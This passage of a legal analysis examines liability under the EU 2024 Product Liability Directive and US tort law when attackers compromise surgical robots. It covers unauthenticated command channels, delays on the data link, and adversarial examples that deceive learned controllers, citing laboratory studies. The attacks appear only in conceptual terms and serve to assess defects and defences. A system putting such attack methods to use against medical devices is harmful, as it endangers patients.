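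Warnings are part of a product's presentation, but according to the directive's preamble they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer could not remedy an open command channel by telling hospitals about it in the manual.

The preamble also adopts much of the Boston Scientific judgment on pacemakers and defibrillators. A court may find a product defective without testing it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could help a patient if the hospital has updated or replaced the robot since the operation. An expert could test another robot from the series with the software version used in the operation.

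### When a vulnerability is a defect

Recital 32 states that a product can be defective "on account of its cybersecurity vulnerability", for example if it does not meet safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. This counters the argument that security has nothing to do with product safety. A recital helps courts interpret the articles but does not create a separate rule, and because Recital 32 says only that such a product "can" be defective, the test in Article 7 still applies. Recital 55 refers more exactly to a vulnerability that makes the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

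Many weaknesses do not meet that description. A flaw that lets an intruder read a robot's maintenance logs may seriously breach confidentiality, but it does not endanger the patient if the logs provide no path to the instruments. A flaw in the command channel may be harmless if a separate check rejects the false command before the motors move. The patient therefore has to show both that the weakness existed and what an attacker could have done to the robot with it.

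Under Article 7(3) and recital 35, a later security update is not enough on its own to make the earlier version defective. Without this rule, every software improvement would give claimants an argument, and manufacturers might hesitate to release improvements. A patient can still use the update's notes as evidence. If the notes describe a way to send false commands to the robot's instruments, the patient can argue that this weakness made the robot unsafe.

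### Responsibility after the sale

The directive's greatest change for adversarial attacks is the concept of the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates itself or through a third party. Most manufacturers of networked robots will therefore keep some control for years after the sale.

The directive can change the date as of which a court judges the robot. Under the older law, that date is when the manufacturer put the robot into circulation. Under Article 7(2)(e), if the manufacturer retains control after that, the date is when the robot leaves its control. A manufacturer that still supplies updates on the day of an attack has not given up control, so a court would presumably judge the robot's software by the expectations of that day. Under Article 7(3), the robot still does not have to match the newest model.

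Article 11(1)(c) keeps the defence for defects that arise after sale, but Article 11(2) removes it if the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control: software, a related service, a substantial modification or a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". If a manufacturer's update in 2028 accidentally opens the command channel of a robot sold in 2027, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by proving that the channel was secure when the robot left the factory. The same is true if an encryption method becomes unsafe in 2028 and the manufacturer does not replace it.

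Recital 51 adds that the 2024 Directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates or upgrades". This can be reconciled with Article 11(2), because nobody can use the Directive to order a manufacturer to write an update, but the manufacturer is liable if a missing update leaves the robot defective and a patient is injured as a result. The recital does little to relieve device makers, because the MDR separately requires them to correct devices that do not comply. The recital also makes an exception to the manufacturer's liability if the owner receives an update but does not install it, as in variant B.

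Although the Directive removes a defence, the patient must still prove the case, and the Directive sets no deadline for updates. An update for a surgical robot needs careful testing because a hasty correction could injure someone. If an intruder uses a new method of attack the day after it appears, the manufacturer can argue that the public was not entitled to expect a finished update by then. This argument weakens with each month of inaction, particularly if the manufacturer did not even advise hospitals to disconnect the robot.

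It is also unclear when control ends. Article 4(5) refers to a manufacturer's ability to supply updates, not its willingness. On a literal interpretation, a company that announces it will no longer support a model remains in control as long as it has the source code and a connection to the robot. That is probably the better interpretation, because otherwise a manufacturer could end its responsibility just by announcing the end of support, even while hospitals were still using the robot. An announced end date might still affect what the public is entitled to expect, since a product's expected lifespan is relevant.

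If an old robot's processor is too weak to run the necessary protection, an update cannot correct the defect, and the manufacturer could argue that it comes from the hardware and not from a missing update. This argument is weak for encryption, which needs little computing power.

Control also affects the development risk defence. Under Article 11(1)(e), the manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Recital 52 refers only to the period of control, which suggests that the defence fails if the defect became discoverable at any point before the injury, although the word "or" might seem to let the manufacturer choose the more favourable time. The stricter reading fits better with the rest of the Directive, since it would be odd to make a manufacturer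 responsible for missing updates and then excuse it because the weakness was undiscoverable on the day of sale.

### Attacks on the data link

In a dispute about an attack on the data link, the manufacturer would benefit from Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's point that it cannot perfectly control the network. Recital 17 of the 2024 Directive partly supports this point. Internet access is not a related service, and according to the recital it would be unreasonable to make manufacturers liable for its shortcomings. If a telephone company's network fails during a remote operation, that failure alone does not make the robot defective.

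The same recital adds, however, that a product which depends on the internet could be defective if it does not stay safe when the connection is lost. A surgical robot probably stays safe if it holds its instruments still, warns the surgical team and lets them withdraw the instruments by hand, even though the operation is interrupted, but probably does not if it completes the last command it received regardless of what is in the way.

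Recital 17 mentions only a loss of connection, but a delay can be just as dangerous. A robot can measure how old a command is and stop if the delay becomes too great, so there is no good reason to treat a slow connection differently from a lost one. The manufacturer would have to choose the limit carefully, because stopping at every brief delay also creates risks.

Altered commands are further from the situation in recital 17. The danger arises because the robot accepts a message that somebody has changed, even if the network delivers every message on time. The manufacturer designed the robot to accept that message, so its lack of control over the hospital's network is no defence. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's view holds for network failures, but not for a robot that accepts whatever the network delivers.

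The manufacturer's position is even weaker if it provides the connection itself. A remote surgery platform that the manufacturer runs, or presents as part of the robot, is likely to be a component within its control. If an intruder alters commands on that platform, the patient can argue that the platform was defective and made the robot defective, even if the robot's own software worked correctly.

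### When an update makes an old robot a new product

A robot sold before 9 December 2026 normally stays under the 1985 Directive. It can move to the new rules if somebody substantially modifies it, because the law then treats it as a new product. If the modification is a software update, the robot counts as new from the day the update takes effect. An ordinary update does not bring a robot under the new rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) is therefore too broad, taken literally, when it states that any substantial modification "or update" may do so.

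Article 4(18) refers first to product safety law for the meaning of a substantial modification. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

A security update that closes a command channel would normally meet neither condition. If a robot was sold in 2024 for use within one operating theatre, an upgrade that lets it receive commands from another city would probably meet both. The upgrade gives the robot a new purpose and exposes it to attacks and delays that the original design avoided. The manufacturer could reply that its first risk assessment already covered remote surgery, so which directive applies could depend on the documents from 2024.

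A patient treated with an older robot might also argue that the 2024 Directive covers a faulty update released in 2027, even if it does not cover the robot. The Directive's definition of a product supports this argument because it now includes software. Otherwise, the maker of an update could avoid the new rules for as long as the old machine stayed in use. But the Directive also describes updates as components of the product, and a manufacturer would argue that the robot's release date determines which rules apply to its components. The courts will have to settle the point.

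A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period in which a patient can claim, but ordinary updates do not. The right to claim over a robot that reached the market in January 2027 therefore ends in January 2037 unless the patient has already sued, even if the manufacturer still controls the software and updates it every month. The period extends to 25 years only if an injury is slow to appear. Hospitals that keep robots for longer than ten years could be using machines for which the manufacturer still has duties under the MDR but is no longer liable under the Directive.

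### Which losses the patient can recover

The 2024 Directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and the destruction or corruption of data. The torn artery in the example case qualifies, but distress without a medically recognised illness would not. Relatives who suffer a loss because of the patient's injury can claim if national law allows it.

The directive's rules on property and data exclude most of what a hospital could lose in an attack. They do not cover damage to the defective robot itself or to property used only for professional purposes. They also exclude data used for professional purposes, even if the data are also used privately, so a hospital could not claim for the destruction of its patient records. But a patient whose own glucose readings disappear from a private device could claim the cost of restoring them.

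If an attacker copies a patient's records rather than destroying them, any compensation has to come from data protection law or another national rule. The Directive also gives no claim to a surgeon whose technique somebody reconstructs from stolen commands, although Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja count such theft as an adversarial failure.

The 1985 Directive allowed member states to cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. Article 15 of the new Directive forbids such limits. The change could matter if an attacker exploited the same weakness in many robots at once.

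### The example case: an open command channel

The robot in the example case reached the market in January 2027, so the 2024 Directive applies. The patient can argue that the robot was defective from the start, because it sent surgical commands over a shared hospital network and could not detect altered ones. The public was entitled to expect better security, and the MDR's rule against unauthorised access probably required it. The manufacturer cannot rely on the defence for defects that arise later, because the weakness already existed in January, or on the development risk defence, because researchers had published the weakness and its remedy in 2015.

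The manufacturer's best argument is that a vulnerability is not automatically a defect and that this robot was safe in its intended surroundings. It could say that its instructions required a separate, protected network and that no binding rule requires commands to be authenticated. A court must consider the instructions, and the argument would be reasonable if the robot had other effective protection, such as a dedicated cable. The argument is weak if the robot was on a shared network, because the manufacturer could foresee that an intruder might enter such a network and built nothing into the robot to stop a false command.

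The patient does not need to rely on the missing update, because the channel was already insecure when the robot was sold. If it had been secure then, the manufacturer might have a serious argument that it had only two months to prepare an update after it learned of the weakness in April. Even so, two months without any correction or warning would make it harder for the manufacturer to argue that the robot was adequately protected. A court would probably find the robot defective.

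### Variant C: a flaw nobody knew about

In variant C, nobody knew of the flaw before the attack. If the robot lacked a check on its commands, the development risk defence would still fail, because a competent security test would have revealed the flaw. The robot would also be found defective, for much the same reasons as in the main example.

The manufacturer's position improves if the flaw was more obscure. Suppose the robot checked every command with a method that experts considered sound, and the intruder had invented a way around it. The manufacturer's best defence would then be that nobody could have discovered the flaw from the knowledge accessible at any time between January and June. It would need evidence from independent experts, since its own engineers' failure to find the flaw proves little. It could also argue that the robot was not defective, because the public cannot expect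 an update against an attack method that nobody has yet discovered.

The patient would look for anything published before the attack that pointed to the flaw. If a university had described the method in May, the defence would probably fail under recital 52, even if nobody at the company had read the paper. The manufacturer would then have to argue that a month was too short to produce a safe update. If no such publication existed, the manufacturer would probably win.

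The result could depend on the country, because Article 18 lets member states exclude the development risk defence. Germany keeps the defence except for genetic engineering products, while Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith. A manufacturer sued in Finland would have to persuade the court that a robot with an undiscoverable flaw was as safe as the public was entitled to expect.

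## How would an American court judge the same robot?

A patient injured through the robot's open command channel would probably have a good claim in an American court, unless the robot had passed the FDA's strictest review. Federal law displaces most state-law claims over devices that pass that review, but most surgical robots reach the market by another route. The patient would argue that the design was defective because the manufacturer could have built in a check on every command at a reasonable cost. The claim would be much harder to win if the attacker had deceived a machine-learning model, because there may be no safer model to compare it with.

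Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, so the rules vary from state to state. Many courts follow the Restatements, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A Restatement binds a court only if the state adopts it. The Second Restatement of 1965 and the Third of 1998 differ on how to judge a design.

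### Three kinds of defect

The law firm Sidley names three common product liability claims: manufacturing defect, design defect and failure to warn. A robot has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the manufacturer's own specification, for example because a worker left a cable loose. It has a design defect if the manufacturer built it as planned but the plan was unreasonably dangerous. A failure to warn means the instructions or warnings were missing or inadequate.

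The open command channel is a design defect because every robot of the model has it. A patient who called it a manufacturing defect would have to show that a particular robot departed from its specification. Yeary (2026), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, describes a patient who lost on this point. His lawyer said many devices of the same model fell short of their specifications, but had no evidence that the patient's own device did.

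Programming mistakes are harder to classify. Suppose the specification requires the robot to check every command, but an error in the code lets some false commands through. The software departs from the specification, as the loose cable does, but every copy has the same error, as it would with a bad design. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* argues that the Third Restatement's drafters, who defined a manufacturing defect as a departure from the intended design, did not anticipate how software failures differ from malfunctions in physical goods.

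The classification matters because a patient who alleges a manufacturing defect does not have to prove that a safer design existed. Giving the patient that advantage would be reasonable here, because the manufacturer had already decided that the robot needed the check.

### When software counts as a product

According to *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026), American courts long treated software as a service and handled complaints about it under the user's contract. This is a small obstacle for a patient injured by a surgical robot, because the robot is a physical product with its control software inside. It matters more if the defect is in something sold separately, such as an online platform for remote surgery.

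The courts have been moving towards treating software as a product, though their reasoning varies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her son's death. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026), so no appeals court will review that ruling.

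Courts in the social media litigation have disagreed on whether the platforms are products. A federal judge in California examined the platforms function by function and found some functions similar enough to physical goods to count as products. A California state court held in October 2023 that the platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims. In March 2026 a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent, a verdict that did not require it to decide whether an app is a product. Bexis (2025) contrasts the function-by-function method with *T.V. v. Grindr*, where a Florida federal court treated a whole dating app as a product.

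Lawyers for manufacturers doubt that these rulings will last. Bexis (2023) objects that the federal ruling on social media matches no state's law. This is a serious criticism because a federal court is supposed to apply state law in such cases. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which takes the defendants' side, points out that if a claimant wins at trial, the defence can take the main questions to an appeal court.

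The distinction drawn in *Garcia* would favour treating a surgical robot's command check as a product, because the check decides whether a motor moves and expresses no ideas. Software that only advises a surgeon is less clearly a product. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes courts as reluctant to treat standalone advisory software as a product, while claimants argue that software embedded in a device should be treated as one.

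Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes two pending Texas lawsuits by stroke victims who allege that AI in the TruDi surgical navigation system contributed to their injuries. One suit alleges that the product was arguably safer before the manufacturer added AI. If so, the earlier version would be an obvious alternative design. The system's current owner says there is no credible evidence of a connection. In July 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi dismissed part of a patient's claim against the maker of a robotic guidance system but allowed the patient to amend it (*Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment*, Mealey's, 2026). As far as the reports show, none of these patients alleges an attack.

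Congress could settle part of the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. It would let injured people sue under federal law within four years, and would cover harm from before its enactment if the suit was filed afterwards, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains.

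The bill would matter most for robots with learned controllers. Its definition of an AI system covers software that can make or facilitate "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions", according to the sponsors' summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The definition less clearly covers a robot that only carries out a surgeon's movements.

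The bill had not moved beyond its introduction by 3 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Other proposals are at an even earlier stage. Hawley announced another bill in September that would make AI companies liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. For now, a patient has to rely on state law.

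### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, which comes from the Second Restatement and resembles the test in the 1985 Directive, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. The Third Restatement adopts the risk-utility test and normally requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk.

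SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that California uses both tests. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), its Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases that jurors can decide from everyday experience. A patient could argue that anybody would expect a surgical instrument to move only when the surgeon moves it. The manufacturer would reply that ordinary people don't know how a robot should behave while someone is attacking its data link. The manufacturer has the better argument, because the jury would need experts to explain what protection was possible. The court would probably apply the risk-utility test for that reason.

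The Third Restatement has a rule for prescription drugs and devices that makes a design defect much harder to prove. The design is defective only if a reasonable doctor who knew the risks and benefits would not use the product for any class of patients. A robot with an open command channel could easily pass that test, since some patients would still benefit from robotic surgery. The rule makes little sense for a robot whose manufacturer could have added a check without changing the surgery. It is easier to justify for drugs, because a chemist often cannot remove a side effect without changing what the drug does, but many courts have declined to adopt it even for them.

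### The cost of authenticating commands

A worked example with invented figures shows how the risk-utility test depends on the chance of an attack. A manufacturer has 1,000 robots in American hospitals, and surgeons use each one for 300 operations a year over ten years, for a total of 3 million operations. Authenticating the commands would cost $5 million across the fleet and prevent 80 per cent of the injuries from attacks. The average injury would cost $1 million, because some patients would die.

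If *p* is the chance that an attack injures the patient in any one operation, the losses that authentication avoids are:

*p* × 3,000,000 × 0.8 × $1,000,000

This exceeds the $5 million cost if *p* is greater than about 1 in 480,000.

| Chance of injury per operation | Injuries without authentication | Injuries avoided | Losses avoided | Worth $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 24 | $24 million | Yes |
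| 1 in 480,000 | 6.25 | 5 | $5 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 | 2.4 | $2.4 million | No |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3 | 0.24 | $0.24 million | No |

The robot's design is the same in every row, but it is defective in the first and acceptable in the last two, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

Past surgery cannot supply the missing figure. An attack could pass for a malfunction, so an attacker could have injured a patient undetected in one of the 1.75 million American robotic procedures from 2000 to 2013. If no attacker did, a rate above about 1 in 580,000 would be unlikely by a standard statistical rule, which would put the chance just below the break-even point. But the rule assumes that each operation carries the same independent risk, whereas an attacker who finds one weakness may use it on many robots in a week.

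The cost is easier to estimate, and the manufacturer may overstate it. The court compares the robot with a design that the manufacturer could have chosen before the sale, so the expense of refitting 1,000 robots in hospitals should not count. If building in the check from the start would have cost $500,000, the break-even chance would fall to about 1 in 4.8 million. Bonaci and colleagues' experiment with encryption suggests that little extra computing would be needed, though the manufacturer would still have to pay for testing and documentation.

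When the evidence is this uncertain, the burden of proof can decide the case. In most states, the patient bears it. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant who shows that the design caused the injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A manufacturer sued there would have to persuade the jury that attacks are rare enough to make the check unnecessary, using the same poor data that would hinder a patient in other states.

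Courts do not require a calculation like this one, and jurors may just compare a modest engineering cost with a torn artery. That comparison is defensible when the protection is cheap and the possible injury is severe. It is less satisfactory when the protection is expensive or interferes with surgery, as a motion detector with frequent false alarms would. A patient who argued that the robot should have had such a protection would need better evidence of how likely an attack was.

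### When an attacker deceives the model

Authenticated commands are a clear alternative to an open channel, but there may be no equivalent for a learned controller that an attacker manipulates with an adversarial example.

Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider a consumer drone whose image recognition fails in this way and causes damage. They cite an argument that any model that still makes some errors on test data will have adversarial examples. Even the best available model makes some errors, so they ask whether a manufacturer that used it would be negligent. They found no industry standard for protection that a court could use to decide this, and noted that courts had generally not held software vendors liable under product liability law for traditional attacks.

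Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, are more willing to blame the company. They argue that failing to anticipate and address such tricks is as irresponsible as having poor security in general. Their main concern is the federal anti-hacking statute, which is hard to apply when nobody breaks into a computer. In one of their examples, someone alters a stop sign so that a driverless car reads it as a speed limit sign. A patient injured by a tricked robot can largely avoid this problem, because a product liability court judges the robot and doesn't require proof that the attacker committed a particular crime.

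Calo and colleagues also suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, might scrutinise companies that release machines that are "too easy" to trick. They do not define "too easy". One workable definition is that the machine was easier to trick than necessary, given the defences available when the company sold it. This is close to the requirement of a reasonable alternative design.

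The evidence on defences is still discouraging. After Jin and colleagues trained their surgical controller on attacked images, it failed most of its trials even without an attack. McGuireWoods ask generally whether a "safer" algorithm is just less effective, and that seems to be true of this controller. A court should not treat a robot that fails most of its ordinary tasks as a reasonable alternative.

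A patient's expert would do better to look at the parts of the robot outside the model. Authenticating the video feed could have stopped Jin and colleagues' attacks without any change to the model, but it would not stop an attacker who changed the lighting in the room. To guard against that, the manufacturer could limit how fast and how far the controller can move an instrument, whatever the video shows. Such a limit would not prevent every injury, since even a small movement can damage an artery, but the patient only has to show that it would have prevented or reduced the injury in this case.

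Continuous supervision by a surgeon is a weaker alternative, because the students in Jin and colleagues' test were slow to notice a problem. A manufacturer that relied on the surgeon to intervene would need to show that a surgeon could stop the robot in time.

The patient might also argue that the safer alternative was an ordinary robot steered by a surgeon. The manufacturer would answer that this is a different product, much as a car is not an alternative design for a motorcycle. The Third Restatement allows liability without an alternative design if the product is so dangerous and so little useful that no reasonable company would sell it. That exception is narrow, but it might apply to a learned controller that did no better than a surgeon and that an attacker could make fail at will. The exception would be harder to invoke if such controllers began to save patients whom surgeons would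 have lost.

All these disputes would be easier to settle if researchers compared attacks and defences on common benchmarks and designed systems that record enough for an investigation, as Siva Kumar and colleagues recommend. A benchmark for surgical controllers would let an expert say whether one robot was unusually easy to deceive. Without one, the parties have to argue from a few laboratory studies, in which every controller may have failed.

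### To whom the manufacturer owes a warning

A manufacturer of medical devices normally warns the doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor understands the risks and decides on the treatment. American lawyers call the doctor a "learned intermediary". In claims over surgical AI, according to Law360's *AI in the Operating Room* (2024), the patient alleges that the manufacturer did not tell the healthcare provider about the device's limitations, and a jury usually decides whether the warnings were adequate.

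In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the manufacturer of a surgical robot must warn the hospital that buys it. Fred Taylor suffered serious complications after a surgeon removed his prostate with a da Vinci robot, in the surgeon's first unsupervised operation of this kind. A jury found for Intuitive, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury about the duty to warn the hospital. Warning the surgeon did not fulfill that duty, because the hospital decides who may use the robot and under what conditions.

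The decision concerned training, but its reasoning is even more persuasive when applied to security. If a hospital's engineers are warned that the command channel accepts altered messages, they can move the robot to a separate network or take it out of use, whereas a surgeon can do little about the problem. However, the ruling rests on Washington's product liability statute, and other states need not follow it.

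In the example case, the manufacturer discovered the weakness three months after the sale. The Third Restatement recognises a duty to warn after sale if a reasonable seller would do so, taking into account how serious the risk is and whether the seller can identify and reach the people who need the warning. A manufacturer that keeps a list of its hospital customers and a maintenance connection to their robots would struggle to argue that it did not know whom to contact. Not every state recognises a continuing duty, but McGuireWoods add that constant software updates give courts a plausible reason to impose one.

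The manufacturer could have sent the warning privately and left out technical details, so any objection that a warning would also inform attackers would not justify two months of silence. The patient would still have to show that the hospital would have acted on the warning before June.

A manufacturer that must warn users about a defect does not necessarily have to repair it. Under the Third Restatement, a manufacturer is generally liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order required the recall, or if the manufacturer started one and carried it out carelessly. American tort law is therefore less demanding than the 2024 Directive, under which a manufacturer can lose a defence by failing to provide a necessary update. But a manufacturer cannot avoid liability for a dangerous design just by warning about it, because the Third Restatement requires a safer design if the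 manufacturer could reasonably have made the robot safer.

### How FDA review can block the claim

Federal law can preempt, or displace, a patient's claim under state law. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. An award of damages can count as such a requirement, because it penalises the manufacturer for not using another design. Whether the patient can sue depends largely on which kind of FDA review the device went through.

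Most surgical robots, including the da Vinci, reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a 510(k)-cleared pacemaker whose wire had failed. The US Supreme Court let the claims proceed. It reasoned that the FDA had compared the pacemaker with older devices without requiring any particular design, so there was no specific federal requirement for state law to contradict.

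Premarket approval, the stricter route, is for the highest-risk devices, which now include pacemakers. The FDA reviews the evidence of safety and effectiveness in detail, and the manufacturer needs permission to change the approved design in ways that affect safety. The Supreme Court noted in *Lohr* that this review took an average of 1,200 hours, compared with 20 for a 510(k) clearance. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with premarket approval had burst during a heart procedure. The Court held that federal law preempted the claims over its design and labelling, because a jury that found the catheter defective would in effect require a different product from the one the FDA had approved.

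*Riegel* still allows a "parallel claim", in which the state duty is the same as a federal one. Suppose the FDA approved a pacemaker that authenticates commands, and the manufacturer shipped some units without authentication. A patient could argue that this breached both the federal approval and the state's rule against manufacturing defects. According to Yeary, a federal appeal court allowed claims of this kind in *Mink v. Smith & Nephew*, but another court refused to apply that reasoning to a patient who could not show that his own device departed from its specification.

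Under *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), a patient cannot base a claim on a manufacturer having hidden a vulnerability from FDA reviewers. In that case, patients injured by bone screws alleged that a consultant had obtained clearance by deceiving the FDA. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claim because policing fraud on the agency is the agency's own job. A patient can still argue that the vulnerability made the robot unreasonably dangerous, because that claim rests on an older state-law duty that does not depend on what the manufacturer told the FDA.

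The newer federal rules on device security could affect both routes. For a device with premarket approval, they may help the patient, who might argue that failing to provide the security updates required by section 524B breached a matching state duty. For a robot with 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer might argue that the FDA now examines security on this route too, and that *Lohr* no longer describes the review accurately. That argument has some basis but is probably too weak to succeed. Section 524B applies to connected devices in general and lets the manufacturer choose the protection, so a jury that expected the robot to authenticate commands would not contradict it.

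These rules have the odd result that a patient who depends on a pacemaker may have less chance of compensation for an attack that exploits a design weakness than a patient who had a single operation with a surgical robot. *Riegel* rests on the idea that the FDA has weighed the device's risks against its benefits. This reasoning is least convincing for security in devices approved before 2023, because their manufacturers did not have to meet section 524B, but preemption does not depend on how thoroughly the FDA examined a particular risk.

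### Lawsuits over products that nobody had attacked

In the United States, owners of vulnerable products have sued before any attack occurred. These suits have mostly failed because a claimant in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one, a requirement called standing.

The case closest to the example is *Ross v. St. Jude Medical*. In August 2016, an investment firm that would profit if St. Jude's share price fell published claims that attackers could interfere with the company's pacemakers and defibrillators. Clinton Ross, who had one of the devices, sued on behalf of patients, alleging that the company had sold them without adequate protection for their wireless communication. He did not allege that anyone had attacked his device. The suit ended without a ruling on whether the devices were defective. The allegation of weak security had some basis, since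 in 2017 the FDA announced a software update to improve the security of about 465,000 of the company's pacemakers in the United States. The FDA said it knew of no patient whom an attack had harmed.

In *Cahen v. Toyota*, car owners alleged that Toyota, Ford and General Motors had sold vehicles whose internal computer networks an attacker could take over. A federal court in California dismissed the case in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2017. The courts found the danger too speculative because the only attacks had been controlled demonstrations. They also rejected the owners' argument that they had overpaid, because the owners had not shown that the weakness reduced the cars' value.

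*Flynn v. FCA* went further because the weakness was better documented. In 2015 two researchers took remote control of a moving Jeep, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles to correct the software. Owners claimed they would have paid less if they had known about the weakness. The case lasted about seven years, until a federal appeals court upheld its dismissal in 2022 because the owners had not produced the evidence of overpayment they needed by that stage.

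A patient with a torn artery clearly has standing, because the injury is physical and has already happened, and does not need to estimate what an insecure robot is worth. The suits were also mainly about financial losses, which tort law is reluctant to compensate when a product has injured nobody. They are therefore poor precedents for a manufacturer facing an injured patient. However, the courts considered remote attacks speculative, and a patient would have to overcome that view when arguing about how likely an attack was.

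People with vulnerable implants but no injury are in a different position in the United States than in Europe, where the Boston Scientific judgment may let them recover the cost of a necessary replacement. An American patient who had surgery to replace an insecure pacemaker could at least cite the surgery as an injury, but one who is only worried about the device would probably be in the same position as the car owners.

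### The example case in an American court

If the manufacturer sold the same robot to an American hospital in January 2027 after 510(k) clearance, *Lohr* would probably protect an injured patient's claim from preemption. The patient would allege a design defect and propose authenticated commands as the alternative, relying on the experiments that Bonaci and colleagues published in 2015. The manufacturer could hardly dispute that authentication was feasible. Its better argument is that attacks on surgical robots are so rare that omitting authentication was reasonable, and it could point to the lack of any proven injury. A jury might accept this, but the patient would have the stronger case because the protection is cheap and the injury could be fatal.

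The failure-to-warn claim would be useful alongside the design claim. The manufacturer knew of the weakness from April and did not tell the hospital, which could have disconnected the robot. In a state that follows *Taylor* and recognises a duty to warn after sale, this claim might be easier to prove than the design claim. The jury would only have to decide whether a reasonable manufacturer with that knowledge would have contacted its customers, without estimating the chance of an attack on an average robot.

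The variants would change the result less than they do in Europe. A robot sold in 2024, as in variant A, would face the same tests, because the United States has no equivalent of the change between the two directives and the relevant research was already nine years old. In variant B, the manufacturer's May update would be a good defense to the failure-to-warn claim if its notice explained the danger. The update would not change the design the manufacturer had sold, but the manufacturer would argue that the hospital's failure to install the update was a superseding cause of the injury.

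In variant C, nobody knew of the flaw, so the patient would lose the failure-to-warn claim unless the manufacturer should have known of it. The design claim would survive if an ordinary security test would have revealed the missing check, because the Third Restatement covers foreseeable risks, not only known ones. If the attacker had defeated a sound check by an entirely new method, the patient could not name a better design available at the time of sale and would probably lose.

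In every version, the patient must also prove that an attack occurred, and a log containing only a fault code is not enough to prove that. Some courts let a jury infer a defect from an unexplained malfunction, but that theory suits a broken machine better than one that worked as designed until an intruder altered its commands.

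## Does the attacker's crime, or the hospital's carelessness, excuse the manufacturer?

Under European law, neither the attacker's crime nor the hospital's carelessness excuses the manufacturer if a defect in its robot contributed to the injury. The manufacturer has to compensate the patient in full and can then try to recover some of the money from others. An American court may treat the attacker's crime as a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the manufacturer of liability, but probably not if the robot lacked a protection against that kind of attack. In both systems, the hospital's ignoring a security update is a better argument for the manufacturer than the attacker's crime.

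### The case for the manufacturer

An intruder deliberately interfered with an operation, while the manufacturer built a machine that worked properly until then. Robertson's *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others* reports that when a mugging leads to such a claim, many people think the mugger should pay, not a more remote defendant who was merely careless. American courts have often been reluctant to hold the remote defendant liable. In a judgment reproduced in CALI's teaching text *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, a court explains that people may normally assume others will obey the law, and that it is unfair to hold them responsible for crimes they had no reason to expect.

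The hospital also ran the network where the attack happened, decided which machines could connect and was better placed than the manufacturer to notice an intruder. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja therefore expect that lawsuits over attacks through the communication channel may favour the manufacturer. They would also let the manufacturer rely on the hospital's breach of security legislation in a Danish claim based on fault.

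The paper is inconsistent about how much the hospital must have contributed for the manufacturer to escape liability. In one passage, the manufacturer escapes if the hospital's breach made the attack much more likely. In another, it remains liable unless the third party's conduct actually caused the failure. The second, stricter view is more convincing, because an injury can have several causes and a court can hold several people liable for it. The intruder's guilt and the hospital's carelessness are good reasons for them to pay, but do not in themselves excuse the manufacturer from liability.

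### The European rule on third parties

Under Article 8 of the 1985 Directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. Article 13 of the European Union's 2024 Directive keeps this rule and adds that a court may not "disallow" the liability either. The addition is useful because, under the older wording, a manufacturer could have argued that a serious crime broke the causal link and so removed its liability altogether rather than reducing it. Recital 55 of the 2024 Directive mentions "a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability of a product".

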